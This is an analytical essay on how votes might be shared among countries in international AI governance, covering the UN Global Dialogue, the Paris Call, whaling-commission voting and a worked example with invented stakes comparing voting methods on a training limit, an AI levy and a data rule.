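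Governments wanted different things from the experts. Britain urged them to agree on and publish a procedure for handling disagreements, which matters for a question as disputed as loss of control. China wanted them to treat help for countries with little AI capacity as a "core issue". The panel published a brief on that subject in November.

### Who came to the Dialogue and who wrote the text

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including those of the G7 and the OECD. Its report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, found that 118 countries belonged to none of them, while seven rich countries belonged to all.

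Far more countries later attended the first Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, though counts differ. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives the lowest, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, which would mean about 30 UN members were absent. The EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* counts more than 170 countries, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says all 193 members took part.

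Guterres said 111 of the countries present had never taken part in any discussion on AI (allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026)). He can't have meant this quite literally, since the Assembly had already debated AI, but this was clearly the first meeting devoted to the subject for many governments. A country could leave the group of 111 just by attending the two-day meeting in Geneva, whereas leaving the group of 118 requires joining an initiative with some commitments in it.

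The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interprets their appointment as an effort to shift attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums. The ambassadors' summary of the discussions was the only text to come out of the meeting. It mentions the protection of children, the need for cooperation, and gaps between countries in access to AI, but it doesn't require developers to act on any of these.

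The Assembly designed the Dialogue this way. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, explain that states meet there to exchange practices and discuss the panel's reports, not to negotiate, and that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. They warned beforehand against two days of scripted national statements. Five-minute statements from all 163 delegations would have taken more than 13 hours.

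Equal voice at a meeting that takes no decisions gives each state only an equal chance to be heard, which has some value for governments that had never been heard before. But Camelli and de Mooij report that American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have no such centres. Those countries can describe in Geneva how AI affects them, but the companies don't have to change anything in response.

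### Guterres's framework and the Paris Call

At a summit in Barbados in November 2026, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that can't do these things alone. The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable, as companies in aviation and medicine are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

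The framework would be less binding than that comparison suggests. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Countries would use the framework to build their own safety systems. The summit's organisers planned no negotiated text and left out military AI, although the people of Minab had more to fear from military AI than from most civilian uses. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to find the support.

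The UN chief justified the framework by saying that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026)). This reasoning comes close to the all-affected principle.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, was more specific about what a small country needs. She agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency. She wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. A buyer can ask for that without a vote, but a large developer would not be very afraid to lose a country of fewer than 300,000 people as a customer.

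Two weeks earlier, French President Emmanuel Macron had instead started with a small group. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The countries were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

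The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut down models within their control, even during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, and Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that a French safety group complained it was too weak. The American treasury secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

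Other governments could join afterwards. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, and two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government. The Dutch government's version of the text, published a day after the Canadian one, adds verification to the list of urgent priorities. About 50 people took part in the original discussions, so most of the world's governments had no part in the draft and can only decide whether to sign it.

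Unlike the Dialogue, the Paris Call got written promises from several frontier AI developers. The promises are voluntary, and the developers helped decide what to promise. Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreeing to the principles. If large markets imposed that condition, the Call could affect developers far more than anything the UN has produced so far, and Tuvalu would have had no say in it.

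### Equal votes on whaling

Members of the whaling commission decide catch limits by vote, with one vote per state. Under its 1946 treaty, any state may join, and changing the limits takes three quarters of the votes cast for or against. In 1982, members voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season, and the ban is still in force.

Stakes in whaling differ widely. Some coastal towns in Japan, Norway and Iceland have partly depended on it for their living. Switzerland and Mongolia are landlocked but have the same vote as those countries. On Brighouse and Fleurbaey's account, a Swiss person who merely detests whaling has no stake in it. The ban may still be justified, because whales, if their interests count, have more to lose than anyone, and a Swiss vote may be one of the few ways to represent them.

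Because a country with no whalers can vote, each side had a reason to recruit new members. The commission roughly doubled in size in the few years before the 1982 vote, mostly through countries that opposed whaling. Later, many small Caribbean, African and Pacific states joined and voted with Japan. In 2006, a declaration that the ban was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32, but lifting the ban would have taken 49 of those 65 votes.

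Critics accused Japan of buying this support with development aid. Atherton Martin, a minister in Dominica, resigned in 2000 over his government's votes with Japan, which he blamed on the promise of aid. A year later a Japanese fisheries official, Masayuki Komatsu, told Australian television that Japan had no military power and relied on diplomacy and aid to win support. The Japanese government denied buying votes.

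Political scientists have tested the accusation by comparing members' votes with the aid they received from Japan, allowing for other differences between countries. *Issue Linkages in International Environmental Policy* (Miller and Dolšak, 2007) and *Foreign Aid and Voting Behavior in an International Organization* (Strand and Tuman, 2012) both found that aid was correlated with votes for Japan's position.

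These studies can't show that the aid changed anyone's mind. Japan may have rewarded governments that already agreed with it. An island state that lives from fishing may dislike bans on catching sea animals and also be a natural place for Japan to build a fishing harbour. The aid it received and the votes it cast would then be correlated even if neither caused the other. Recorded votes also reveal little about the decision to join. If aid persuaded a government to become a member, the aid changed the result even if that government then voted as it pleased.

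Opponents of whaling also used pressure. Japan exercised its right under the treaty to object to the 1982 ban, but withdrew the objection after the United States threatened Japan's fishing rights in American waters.

### Why equal votes are cheap to buy

Suppose an AI rule is worth $1 million to Tuvalu and $1 billion to the Philippines, and a developer state wants to defeat it. Tuvalu would gain by switching sides for slightly more than $1 million, while the Philippines would need more than $1 billion. If each state has one vote, the states with the least at stake therefore have the cheapest votes. If votes were proportional to stakes, the Philippines would have 1,000 votes for each of Tuvalu's, and a vote would cost about $1 million in either country.

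This assumes that a government wants full compensation for its people. An official who keeps the money may sell the country's votes for much less. Proportional votes protect against bargains between governments, but they make some corrupt officials more valuable to bribe, since a bribe in Manila would buy 1,000 votes instead of one.

A developer state could seek votes on AI without offering money, by giving other governments access to AI chips or to its best models. Many governments would have good reasons to accept. Participants in the Barbados summit asked for regional pools of AI chips for countries that have none.

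Secret ballots would make votes harder to buy, because the buyer couldn't check how a state had voted. Japan itself repeatedly proposed them in the whaling commission, arguing that they would protect small states from pressure by anti-whaling campaigners. But secret ballots would also stop citizens from checking how their own government had voted, which may be the greater loss for people in a poor country with a strong interest in AI rules.

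Whaling states could also escape the ban without buying votes. Norway kept its objection to the ban and still hunts whales. Japan left the commission in 2019, after members voted 41 to 27 against its plan to bring back commercial whaling, and now hunts in its own waters. The majority has therefore never fully controlled the countries that whale most. This did limited damage, because Norwegian whaling doesn't stop other countries from protecting whales along their own coasts. But a single developer outside a ban on AI training could defeat the ban's purpose.

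### How people want votes shared

Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera (2022), in *Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations*, asked people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States what kind of UN they would prefer. Participants compared imaginary versions of it that differed at random in nine respects, including how states or their citizens would be represented. If people choose versions with a certain feature more often than otherwise similar versions without it, the feature itself must be the reason.

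Many participants wanted the UN to keep its authority over member states or gain more. They also favoured giving control to bodies that would represent each country's citizens more directly. This fits the view that individuals are owed a say and that a government votes only on their behalf. Participants' preferences also depended on whether a change would increase or reduce their own country's influence, so people share some of their governments' bias when they judge voting rules.

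The choice of countries therefore matters. The average UN member has about 42 million people, and a country of that size would have the same share of the votes whether each state had one vote or votes were allocated by population. Spain and Argentina are slightly larger, and the other four are much larger, so none of the six would lose if votes were allocated by population, while about four in five UN members would. The experiment included nobody from Tuvalu or any other country that gains greatly from equal votes.

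### The case for one vote per state

Under one vote per state, governments can vote on a rule without first agreeing on how much harm AI poses to each country. Such agreement would be hard to reach. Economists rank the United States, the Philippines and Ethiopia in a different order depending on how they measure the threat to jobs, and experts disagree on the probability of losing control of AI.

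Equal votes can produce better decisions than votes weighted by stake when the stakes are measured badly. Suppose one state would lose 3 points from a rule and two others would each gain 2. The rule does more good than harm, and equal votes pass it by two to one. If the first state persuades officials that it would lose 6, stake weights defeat the rule by 6 votes to 4. But if it really would lose 30, equal votes would still pass the rule, which would be a much larger mistake. One vote per state is the safer choice where errors in measuring stakes are likely to be larger than the real differences between them. That may be true of some rules on testing and reporting, but it is hardly true of a rule that would close down one country's main industry.

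A state with an equal vote also doesn't have to prove that its people matter enough to count. Mottley complained in Barbados that small states often have no chance to give their view of rules that affect them. Under proportional voice, an official would have to tell her how little Barbados had to lose, and fixed weights would turn that judgement into a lasting rank. One objection is that people have standing too, and one vote per state gives an Indian a tiny fraction of a Barbadian's influence. It also gives equal standing to dictators who have never asked their people what they want.

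Much of the harm that poor countries suffer may go unrecorded, which gives them another reason to distrust stake weights. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. Suppose AI agents carry out 100 equally harmful attacks in each of two countries, and one country detects 80 of them while the other detects 5. If votes were proportional to recorded attacks, the first country would get 16 times as many votes for the same harm.

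Language causes a similar problem. The UN panel's November brief, as allAfrica reports, found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. A developer that tests its model only in English won't find those failures. Other harms have not happened yet, such as the loss of office jobs that Ethiopia might have gained without AI. If a government knows enough to foresee such harms, an equal vote lets it act on its concerns before anyone can measure them.

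In Barberà and Jackson's formula, founders who can't tell whose people will have more at stake should assume the same stake per person, so population still affects the weights. Not knowing the stakes is therefore not by itself a reason to count states instead of people, and the case for giving Tuvalu as many votes as India rests mainly on the equal standing of states. The danger of overlooking harms to a small country supports a more modest guarantee of a minimum number of votes, whatever its estimated stake. The coffee organisation's five basic votes work this way, at least for members that pay their fees.

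## A worked allocation of votes on three frontier AI rules

How much the voting method matters depends on the rule and on who has most at stake in it. This example uses an imaginary council of the United States, China, India, the Philippines, Kenya and Tuvalu, which votes on three rules. The training limit would stop the largest training runs. The levy would tax AI services and use the money to support people who lose outsourcing jobs to AI. The data rule would make developers get consent and pay for training data, and give data workers better pay and conditions.

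### What each country has at stake

Apart from Tuvalu's, the populations below are Worldometer's figures for 2026, rounded to the nearest ten million. The stakes are made up to show how the methods work.

One point is the benefit one person gets from the training limit making a catastrophe less likely, before subtracting the limit's harms. A person who loses a job loses 0.1 points. If losing a job is a hundredth as bad as dying, death is a loss of 10 points, so a gain of 1 point means the limit cuts a person's chance of death by ten percentage points, which is a large benefit. The limit also delays useful AI and reduces some people's income. Suppose each American loses 0.02 points as a result, each Chinese person 0.01 and everyone else 0.002.

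For the levy, we assume the extreme case in which AI eliminates all 1.9 million outsourcing jobs in the Philippines, 6 million technology jobs in India and 100,000 jobs in Kenya, and the payments fully compensate for the losses. Higher prices for AI services count as a loss of 6 points for every 10,000 Americans and 1 point for every 10,000 people elsewhere.

Under the data rule, every 10,000 Americans lose 10 points, even counting the payments to American writers, because American developers have to trace, license and pay for so much data. Every 10,000 Kenyans lose 2 points, because those who miss out on planned data jobs lose more than existing data workers gain. In the other four countries, every 10,000 people gain 1 point.

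Each government votes for whatever gives its people the higher total, and only that net total counts towards its votes.

| | People (millions) | Training limit (millions of points) | Levy (thousands of points) | Data rule (thousands of points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 350 | +343 | −210 | −350 |
| China | 1,410 | +1,396 | −141 | +141 |
| India | 1,480 | +1,477 | +452 | +148 |
| Philippines | 120 | +120 | +178 | +12 |
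| Kenya | 60 | +60 | +4 | −12 |
| Tuvalu | 0.01 | +0.01 | −0.001 | +0.001 |
| Total | 3,420 | +3,396 | +283 | −61 |

The figures for the training limit leave out jobs. If the limit also saved all 1.9 million Philippine outsourcing jobs, that would add 190,000 points to the country's 120 million, raising its weight by only about 0.2 per cent. On the levy, the same jobs account for almost all of the Philippines' stake.

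### The votes and the results

The next table gives each country's percentage of the votes. The two methods that depend on stakes have three numbers per country, for the limit, the levy and the data rule, in that order. A zero means less than half a per cent.

| | One vote per state | Population | Square root of population | Proportional voice | Equal total per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 17 | 10 | 16 | 10 / 21 / 53 | 10 / 22 / 53 |
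| China | 17 | 41 | 33 | 41 / 14 / 21 | 41 / 14 / 21 |
| India | 17 | 43 | 34 | 43 / 46 / 22 | 43 / 46 / 22 |
| Philippines | 17 | 4 | 10 | 4 / 18 / 2 | 4 / 18 / 2 |
| Kenya | 17 | 2 | 7 | 2 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 2 |
| Tuvalu | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |

Under proportional voice, the Philippines has 18 per cent of the votes on the levy, about five times its share of the population. The United States has over half the votes on the data rule, because it has more to lose from that rule than the other five countries combined have at stake.

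A rule passes if it gets more than half the votes.

| | Training limit | Levy | Data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | Passes 6–0 | Fails 3–3 | Passes 4–2 |
| Population | Passes unanimously | Fails, 49% to 51% | Passes, 88% to 12% |
| Square root of population | Passes unanimously | Passes, 50.4% to 49.6% | Passes, 77% to 23% |
| Proportional voice | Passes unanimously | Passes, 64% to 36% | Fails, 45% to 55% |
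| Equal total per person | Passes unanimously | Passes, 64% to 36% | Fails, 45% to 55% |

Under proportional voice, the option with the higher total wins every time, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem guarantees. Giving each person an equal total produces nearly the same votes here, because the danger makes each person's stakes add up to about 1 point.

With one vote per state, Tuvalu's vote decides whether the levy passes. Tuvalu loses 1 point in total, the equivalent of ten lost jobs, and its vote against produces a tie that denies support to 8 million workers. Supporters could win Tuvalu over by exempting it from the levy, which would cost them almost nothing. But any of the six governments could demand a similar favour in return for a deciding vote, and some would ask for more than an exemption.

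If votes are weighted by population, any two of India, China and the United States have a majority, so the Philippines, Kenya and Tuvalu have no power. The United States has as much power as India, with a quarter of the votes. With a two-thirds threshold, India and China could pass any rule together and each could block any rule alone, so the United States would have no power either.

The levy's victory under square-root weights means little. If India had 5 per cent fewer people, the levy would fail.

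### If the danger is smaller

Now suppose everything else stays the same, but the limit cuts each person's chance of death by only one in 2,000. That reduction is worth 0.005 points per person instead of 1.

The limit now harms Americans and Chinese people more than it benefits them. The United States loses 5.25 million points and China 7.05 million, while the other four countries gain about 5 million between them. The levy and the data rule have the same effects as before.

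| | Training limit | Levy | Data rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | Passes 4–2 | Fails 3–3 | Passes 4–2 |
| Population | **Fails**, 49% to 51% | Fails, 49% to 51% | Passes, 88% to 12% |
| Square root of population | Passes, 50.4% to 49.6% | Passes, 50.4% to 49.6% | Passes, 77% to 23% |
| Proportional voice | **Fails**, 29% to 71% | Passes, 64% to 36% | Fails, 45% to 55% |
| Equal total per person | **Fails**, 46% to 54% | Passes, 81% to 19% | **Passes**, 75% to 25% |

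The results in bold have reversed. The limit now does more harm than good, but it still passes under one vote per state and under square-root weights, since neither method depends on how much the two losing countries lose.

The result on the data rule flips when each person has the same total vote, although nobody's stake in that rule has changed. When the danger was large, everyone put almost their whole vote on the limit, and an American put about ten times as much weight on the data rule as an Indian did. With a smaller danger, both have more of their vote left for other rules. But Americans still have a lot to lose from the limit and must keep most of their vote for it, so an American now puts only twice as much weight on the data rule as an Indian. Whether Kenyan data workers get a better contract can therefore depend on how likely an AI catastrophe is thought to be.

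Jobs also matter more in this version. Saving 1.9 million outsourcing jobs would raise the Philippines' weight on the limit by about half, instead of by 0.2 per cent.

The United States would favour the limit again even if the danger were fairly small. Americans break even when the limit cuts their chance of death by one in 500, and Chinese people when it cuts theirs by one in 1,000. Someone who shares Paul Christiano's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of an AI takeover within a year, and expects a takeover to kill everyone, should want the limit even if it removed only a fiftieth of that danger. A government that cares more about its AI companies than about its other citizens might require a larger reduction in risk before supporting the limit.

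### One vote on all three rules

Negotiators often combine several rules in one treaty that states must accept or reject as a whole. In the original example, with the large danger, all six countries would vote for a treaty combining all three rules. The United States would lose 560,000 points from the levy and the data rule, but it would gain 343 million from the limit. The data rule would therefore pass under every voting method, although it does more harm than good and would fail on its own under proportional voice.

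Under proportional voice, members can compare only the options on the ballot. If the choice is between the package and nothing, the package is much better. Removing the data rule would be better still, but members can do that only if it is put to a vote. If any member may propose an amendment, the package without the data rule beats the full package by 55 per cent to 45, the same margin by which the data rule loses on its own.

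The levy, like the limit, can get another rule passed when the two are packaged together. Suppose the package contains only the levy and the data rule. China and Tuvalu lose as much from one rule as they gain from the other. India and the Philippines together gain 790,000 points, while the United States and Kenya together lose 568,000, so the package passes under proportional voice. The package is worth 222,000 points in total, compared with 283,000 for the levy alone.

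Combining the three rules into one package has the opposite effect when the danger is small. Under proportional voice, the package fails by 69 per cent to 31, and displaced workers lose a levy that would have passed by itself. With one vote per state, the package passes 4–2. Tuvalu supports it because it gains 30 points from the limit and loses only 1 from the levy, which would otherwise have failed.

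Giving each person an equal total to divide among the rules has no purpose if the rules are voted on as a single package. Everyone would put their whole vote on the package, and the method would become ordinary population weighting. A chairperson who combined the rules would therefore change each country's votes as well as the question.

### States that would rather stay out

All these results assume that the six states stay in the council and obey its decisions. Macé and Treibich (2021), in *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, looked at what happens when countries are free to leave or disobey. They started from the weights that Barberà and Jackson found to do the most good, which follow each country's stakes, and added the condition that no country be worse off inside the organisation than outside it. To meet this condition, the countries that gain least from cooperating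 need more votes than their stakes warrant.

Slides of an earlier version, *On the Weights of Sovereign Nations* (2018), contain an example with five countries that repeatedly decide whether to impose embargoes on tax havens. An embargo works only if all five apply it. Four of the countries usually favor an embargo, since each would gain 2 points from it two times out of three and lose 1 otherwise. The fifth is usually opposed, since it would gain 1 point one time in three and lose 2 otherwise. The gap between a good and a bad embargo is 3 points for every country, so all five have equal stakes, and equal votes do the most good overall.

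Equal votes would also drive the reluctant country away. These are the average gains per decision:

| | Reluctant country | Each of the others | All five |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| One vote each, simple majority | −0.49 | 0.94 | 3.26 |
| Three votes for the reluctant country | 0.07 | 0.60 | 2.47 |
| Three votes and a veto | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.68 |

If the reluctant country has three votes and each of the other four has one, it loses only when all four disagree with it. This allocation leaves it exactly as well off as it would be outside the group, so it is just willing to join. The group as a whole does worse than it would with equal votes, but about four times as well as it would without cooperation.

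Three votes are enough only if somebody can make the reluctant country carry out embargoes it dislikes. Otherwise it will ignore them, because doing so saves it 2 points and it loses nothing if cooperation later breaks down. Macé and Treibich therefore give it a veto, so that it never has to apply an embargo against its will. The other four might also have to carry out decisions they dislike, but they benefit just enough from future embargoes to make obeying worthwhile.

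In slides for AMSE (2019), the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, Macé and Treibich apply this to the UN Security Council, whose permanent members would not have joined the UN without a veto. They quote the American senator Tom Connally, who told delegates in San Francisco in 1945 that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but people would then ask, "Where is the Charter?"

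The United States and China are the obvious candidates for extra weight on frontier AI rules, because other states would find it hard to enforce a training limit against either of them. Whether they need extra weight depends on the size of the danger. In the original example, the limit is worth 343 million points to the United States and nearly 1.4 billion to China. Neither would make the limit collapse to escape a levy that loses them 210,000 and 141,000 points respectively. Macé and Treibich found something similar when they compared countries that differ only in population. If cooperation brings large gains and countries care enough about the future, no country needs a veto. If countries care too little about the future, the best rule they will all obey is unanimity, and sometimes no rule works.

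The hard case is a danger between the large one and the small one. Suppose the limit cuts each person's chance of death by three in 2,000. The United States loses 1.75 million points, while the other five countries gain 28.6 million. The limit would pass under every method in the tables, and the United States would have good reason to leave the council. To block the limit under proportional voice, it would need more than 16 times the votes its stake justifies. Giving it those votes would keep it in the council, but the limit would fail.

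In the embargo example, a few extra votes help because a country votes every year and can lose some decisions but still gain overall. The training limit is a single large decision, so compensation would work better. The other countries could give the United States something worth 2 million points and still keep most of their gains. Dropping the levy and the data rule would save Americans only 0.56 million points, so the others would have to add money or trade concessions. They could also make staying outside less attractive, for example by withholding the machines that make advanced chips, though none of the other five council members makes the most advanced machines.

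In Macé and Treibich's comparison of countries that differ only in population, votes should follow population, except that all the smallest countries should get the same minimum. Without it, they would give up control of their own affairs for almost no influence over the group. In the model, cooperation collapses if a single country refuses to join, but a training limit would still work without Tuvalu. The argument therefore supports extra votes for the United States and China much more strongly than for Tuvalu, whose best claim to a minimum is still the danger that others will overlook its losses.

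A government's reluctance to accept a limit depends on how large it believes the danger is, and it may be wrong. If the American government underestimates the risk of losing control of AI, it will think it has little to gain from a limit, and this method will give it more votes or a veto. The least worried government would then have the most control over how cautious the others can be. Reaching any agreement may require accepting this, but that is a poor reason to call the resulting votes fair.

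### Votes by investment

Some proposals for governing AI give the United States most of the votes from the start. Forethought, a research organisation, has used Intelsat, an international satellite organisation, as its model. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global communications system. Members put in capital, and their votes depended on how much they used the system.

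The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes in Intelsat, and its share could not fall below 50.5 per cent, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). For fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of other members with 12.5 per cent of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States needed at least some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could only delay them.

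The arrangement was temporary. The United States accepted a promise to renegotiate in order to get a quick agreement that suited it, and from 1973 it could hold no more than 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the satellites. Extra voting weight for a reluctant country can therefore be temporary. But the Americans expected their technological lead in satellites to shrink, and they would have less reason to give up votes later if they expected their lead in AI to grow.

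Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A joint project would build it, and members would ban frontier training elsewhere. Votes would follow shares in the project:

| | Share |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
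| Eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands | 15% |
| Reserved for all countries that follow the rules | 10% |
| For sale to other countries and to companies (companies get no vote) | 23% |

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what values to give it, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision but not pass one alone. China would not be a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would refuse to accept it as one, but it could buy in later.

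Half of the reserved 10 per cent would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified, the Philippines would get about 0.1 per cent of the shares, India 0.9 per cent and Tuvalu 0.03 per cent. India would have about 35 times Tuvalu's share, a compromise between treating countries equally and treating people equally. But it is doubtful that these shares would carry votes, because the draft treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of membership. A country that followed the rules without investing might receive only profits.

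In the six-state example, under American control, the training limit would pass if the danger is large and fail if it is small. The levy and the data rule would fail either way. Investment measures what a country has put into AI, but the people who might lose most are often in countries that can't afford to invest. Forethought accepts that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control.

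This is close to Macé and Treibich's reason for extra weight, but the United States gets far more here than it would take to persuade it to join. Forethought lists several advantages to the United States of sharing the project, such as lower costs, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. If these are worth as much as Forethought thinks, the other founders could bargain for a larger share. Forethought's history of Intelsat also suggests that U.S. allies have more bargaining power now than in 1964. The United States could have built satellites without them, but its AI companies depend on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch machines for making those chips.

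### Supervision without votes

The opposite approach gives affected countries rights but no particular number of votes. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) with contributors from companies and universities in several countries. The paper calls for the leading developers to take responsibility for assessing and managing the risks of frontier models, while affected parties exercise "supervisory rights". It also objects that developing countries carry heavy compliance burdens and have hardly any influence on decisions.

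The paper does not define affected parties or say what they could do if they disagreed with a developer, but its other proposals give some idea. Hearings would examine whether major decisions had followed a fair and representative process. Regular reviews would check whether governments had kept their promises, and governments, companies and members of the public could take disputes to binding arbitration. A platform with a mandate from the UN General Assembly would coordinate the system.

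Binding arbitration could help Kenyan data workers more than Kenya's vote does. In the six-state council, their government votes against the data rule on behalf of the larger group that wants new jobs. If the workers could bring a case themselves, they wouldn't depend on that vote. Arbitrators could order a developer to pay what it owed under the data rule, but they need a rule to apply, so if the council had rejected it, the workers might have no claim.

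Supervision is weaker for the training limit. A hearing might find that a developer had ignored evidence from the Philippines and require a new assessment, but the developer could then reach the same conclusion. If the danger might be irreversible, it matters most whether anyone outside the developer's country could stop a training run during the hearing. The framework paper calls for emergency measures to suspend hazardous research, but it doesn't specify which countries could trigger them or how many would have to agree.

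### Exaggerated claims and who would check them

A country with proportional voice has a reason to exaggerate any harm it might suffer. Suppose AI would eliminate only half as many jobs as in the six-state example. The levy's harms would then exceed its benefits by 117,000 points, and countries voting honestly would reject it. If India and the Philippines claimed twice their true job losses, the levy would pass by 630,000 votes to 352,000. They would have a second reason to exaggerate, because larger claimed losses would bring them more money from the levy.

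The countries that pay can do the same. In the original example, the levy does more good than harm, but the United States could defeat it by claiming three times its real costs.

Intelsat shows that a country can inflate its share without lying. Members' first votes depended on estimates of their international telephone traffic, but domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres also counted. This favoured the United States, whose calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico could qualify. Auditors could have confirmed every call and still produced too high a figure, because the definition included these domestic calls. For the levy, governments would argue over whether a "lost job" includes a post that a firm never filled or a worker on unpaid suspension.

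The UN's scientific panel has no power to demand the records needed to check claims, such as payroll records from a call centre in Cebu or accounts from an AI company in California. The framework paper's platform might have more power, since the paper calls for companies to carry out standard risk assessments and share the results. But the General Assembly would give the platform its mandate, and most of the Assembly's members would rather receive money from a levy than pay it. Either side would find it harder to control a panel of three auditors, with one chosen by the payers, one by the claimants and the third by the other two. Commercial arbitrators are often chosen this way.

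Many losses in poor countries go unrecorded, so the auditors could use household surveys where payroll records are missing and publish a range instead of a single figure.

The council may need only a range from the auditors. In the six-state example, the levy does more good than harm if AI eliminates more than about 5.2 million of the 8 million jobs. If the auditors' range is 6 to 8 million, the levy should pass, and there is no need to argue over the exact number. If the range is 3 to 7 million, the auditors can't determine whether the levy would do more good than harm, and voters should know that the result depends on a guess.

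Auditors who can measure the stakes precisely have a lot of power. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want a vote even when such measurement is possible, because officials may not know which option is better for each person. On the levy, the better option is obvious for most of the countries, since India and the Philippines gain while the United States and China pay. The auditors' figures therefore determine the result before anybody votes, and governments would lobby the auditors instead of each other.

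Claims of reluctance to cooperate are even harder to check than claims of harm. If the council gave extra votes to states that might leave, as Macé and Treibich recommend, the United States would benefit from saying that it gained little from cooperation, and payroll records could not show whether it was bluffing. It might have to claim a huge stake under one voting method and little benefit under the other, which would at least make some of its exaggerations easier to spot.

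The council could avoid part of the problem by adopting the levy now but collecting it only after independent counts showed that AI had eliminated 5.2 million outsourcing jobs. Governments would no longer need to agree on a forecast and would gain nothing by inflating one. They would still argue over the count, and the people who lost their jobs first would wait longest for help.
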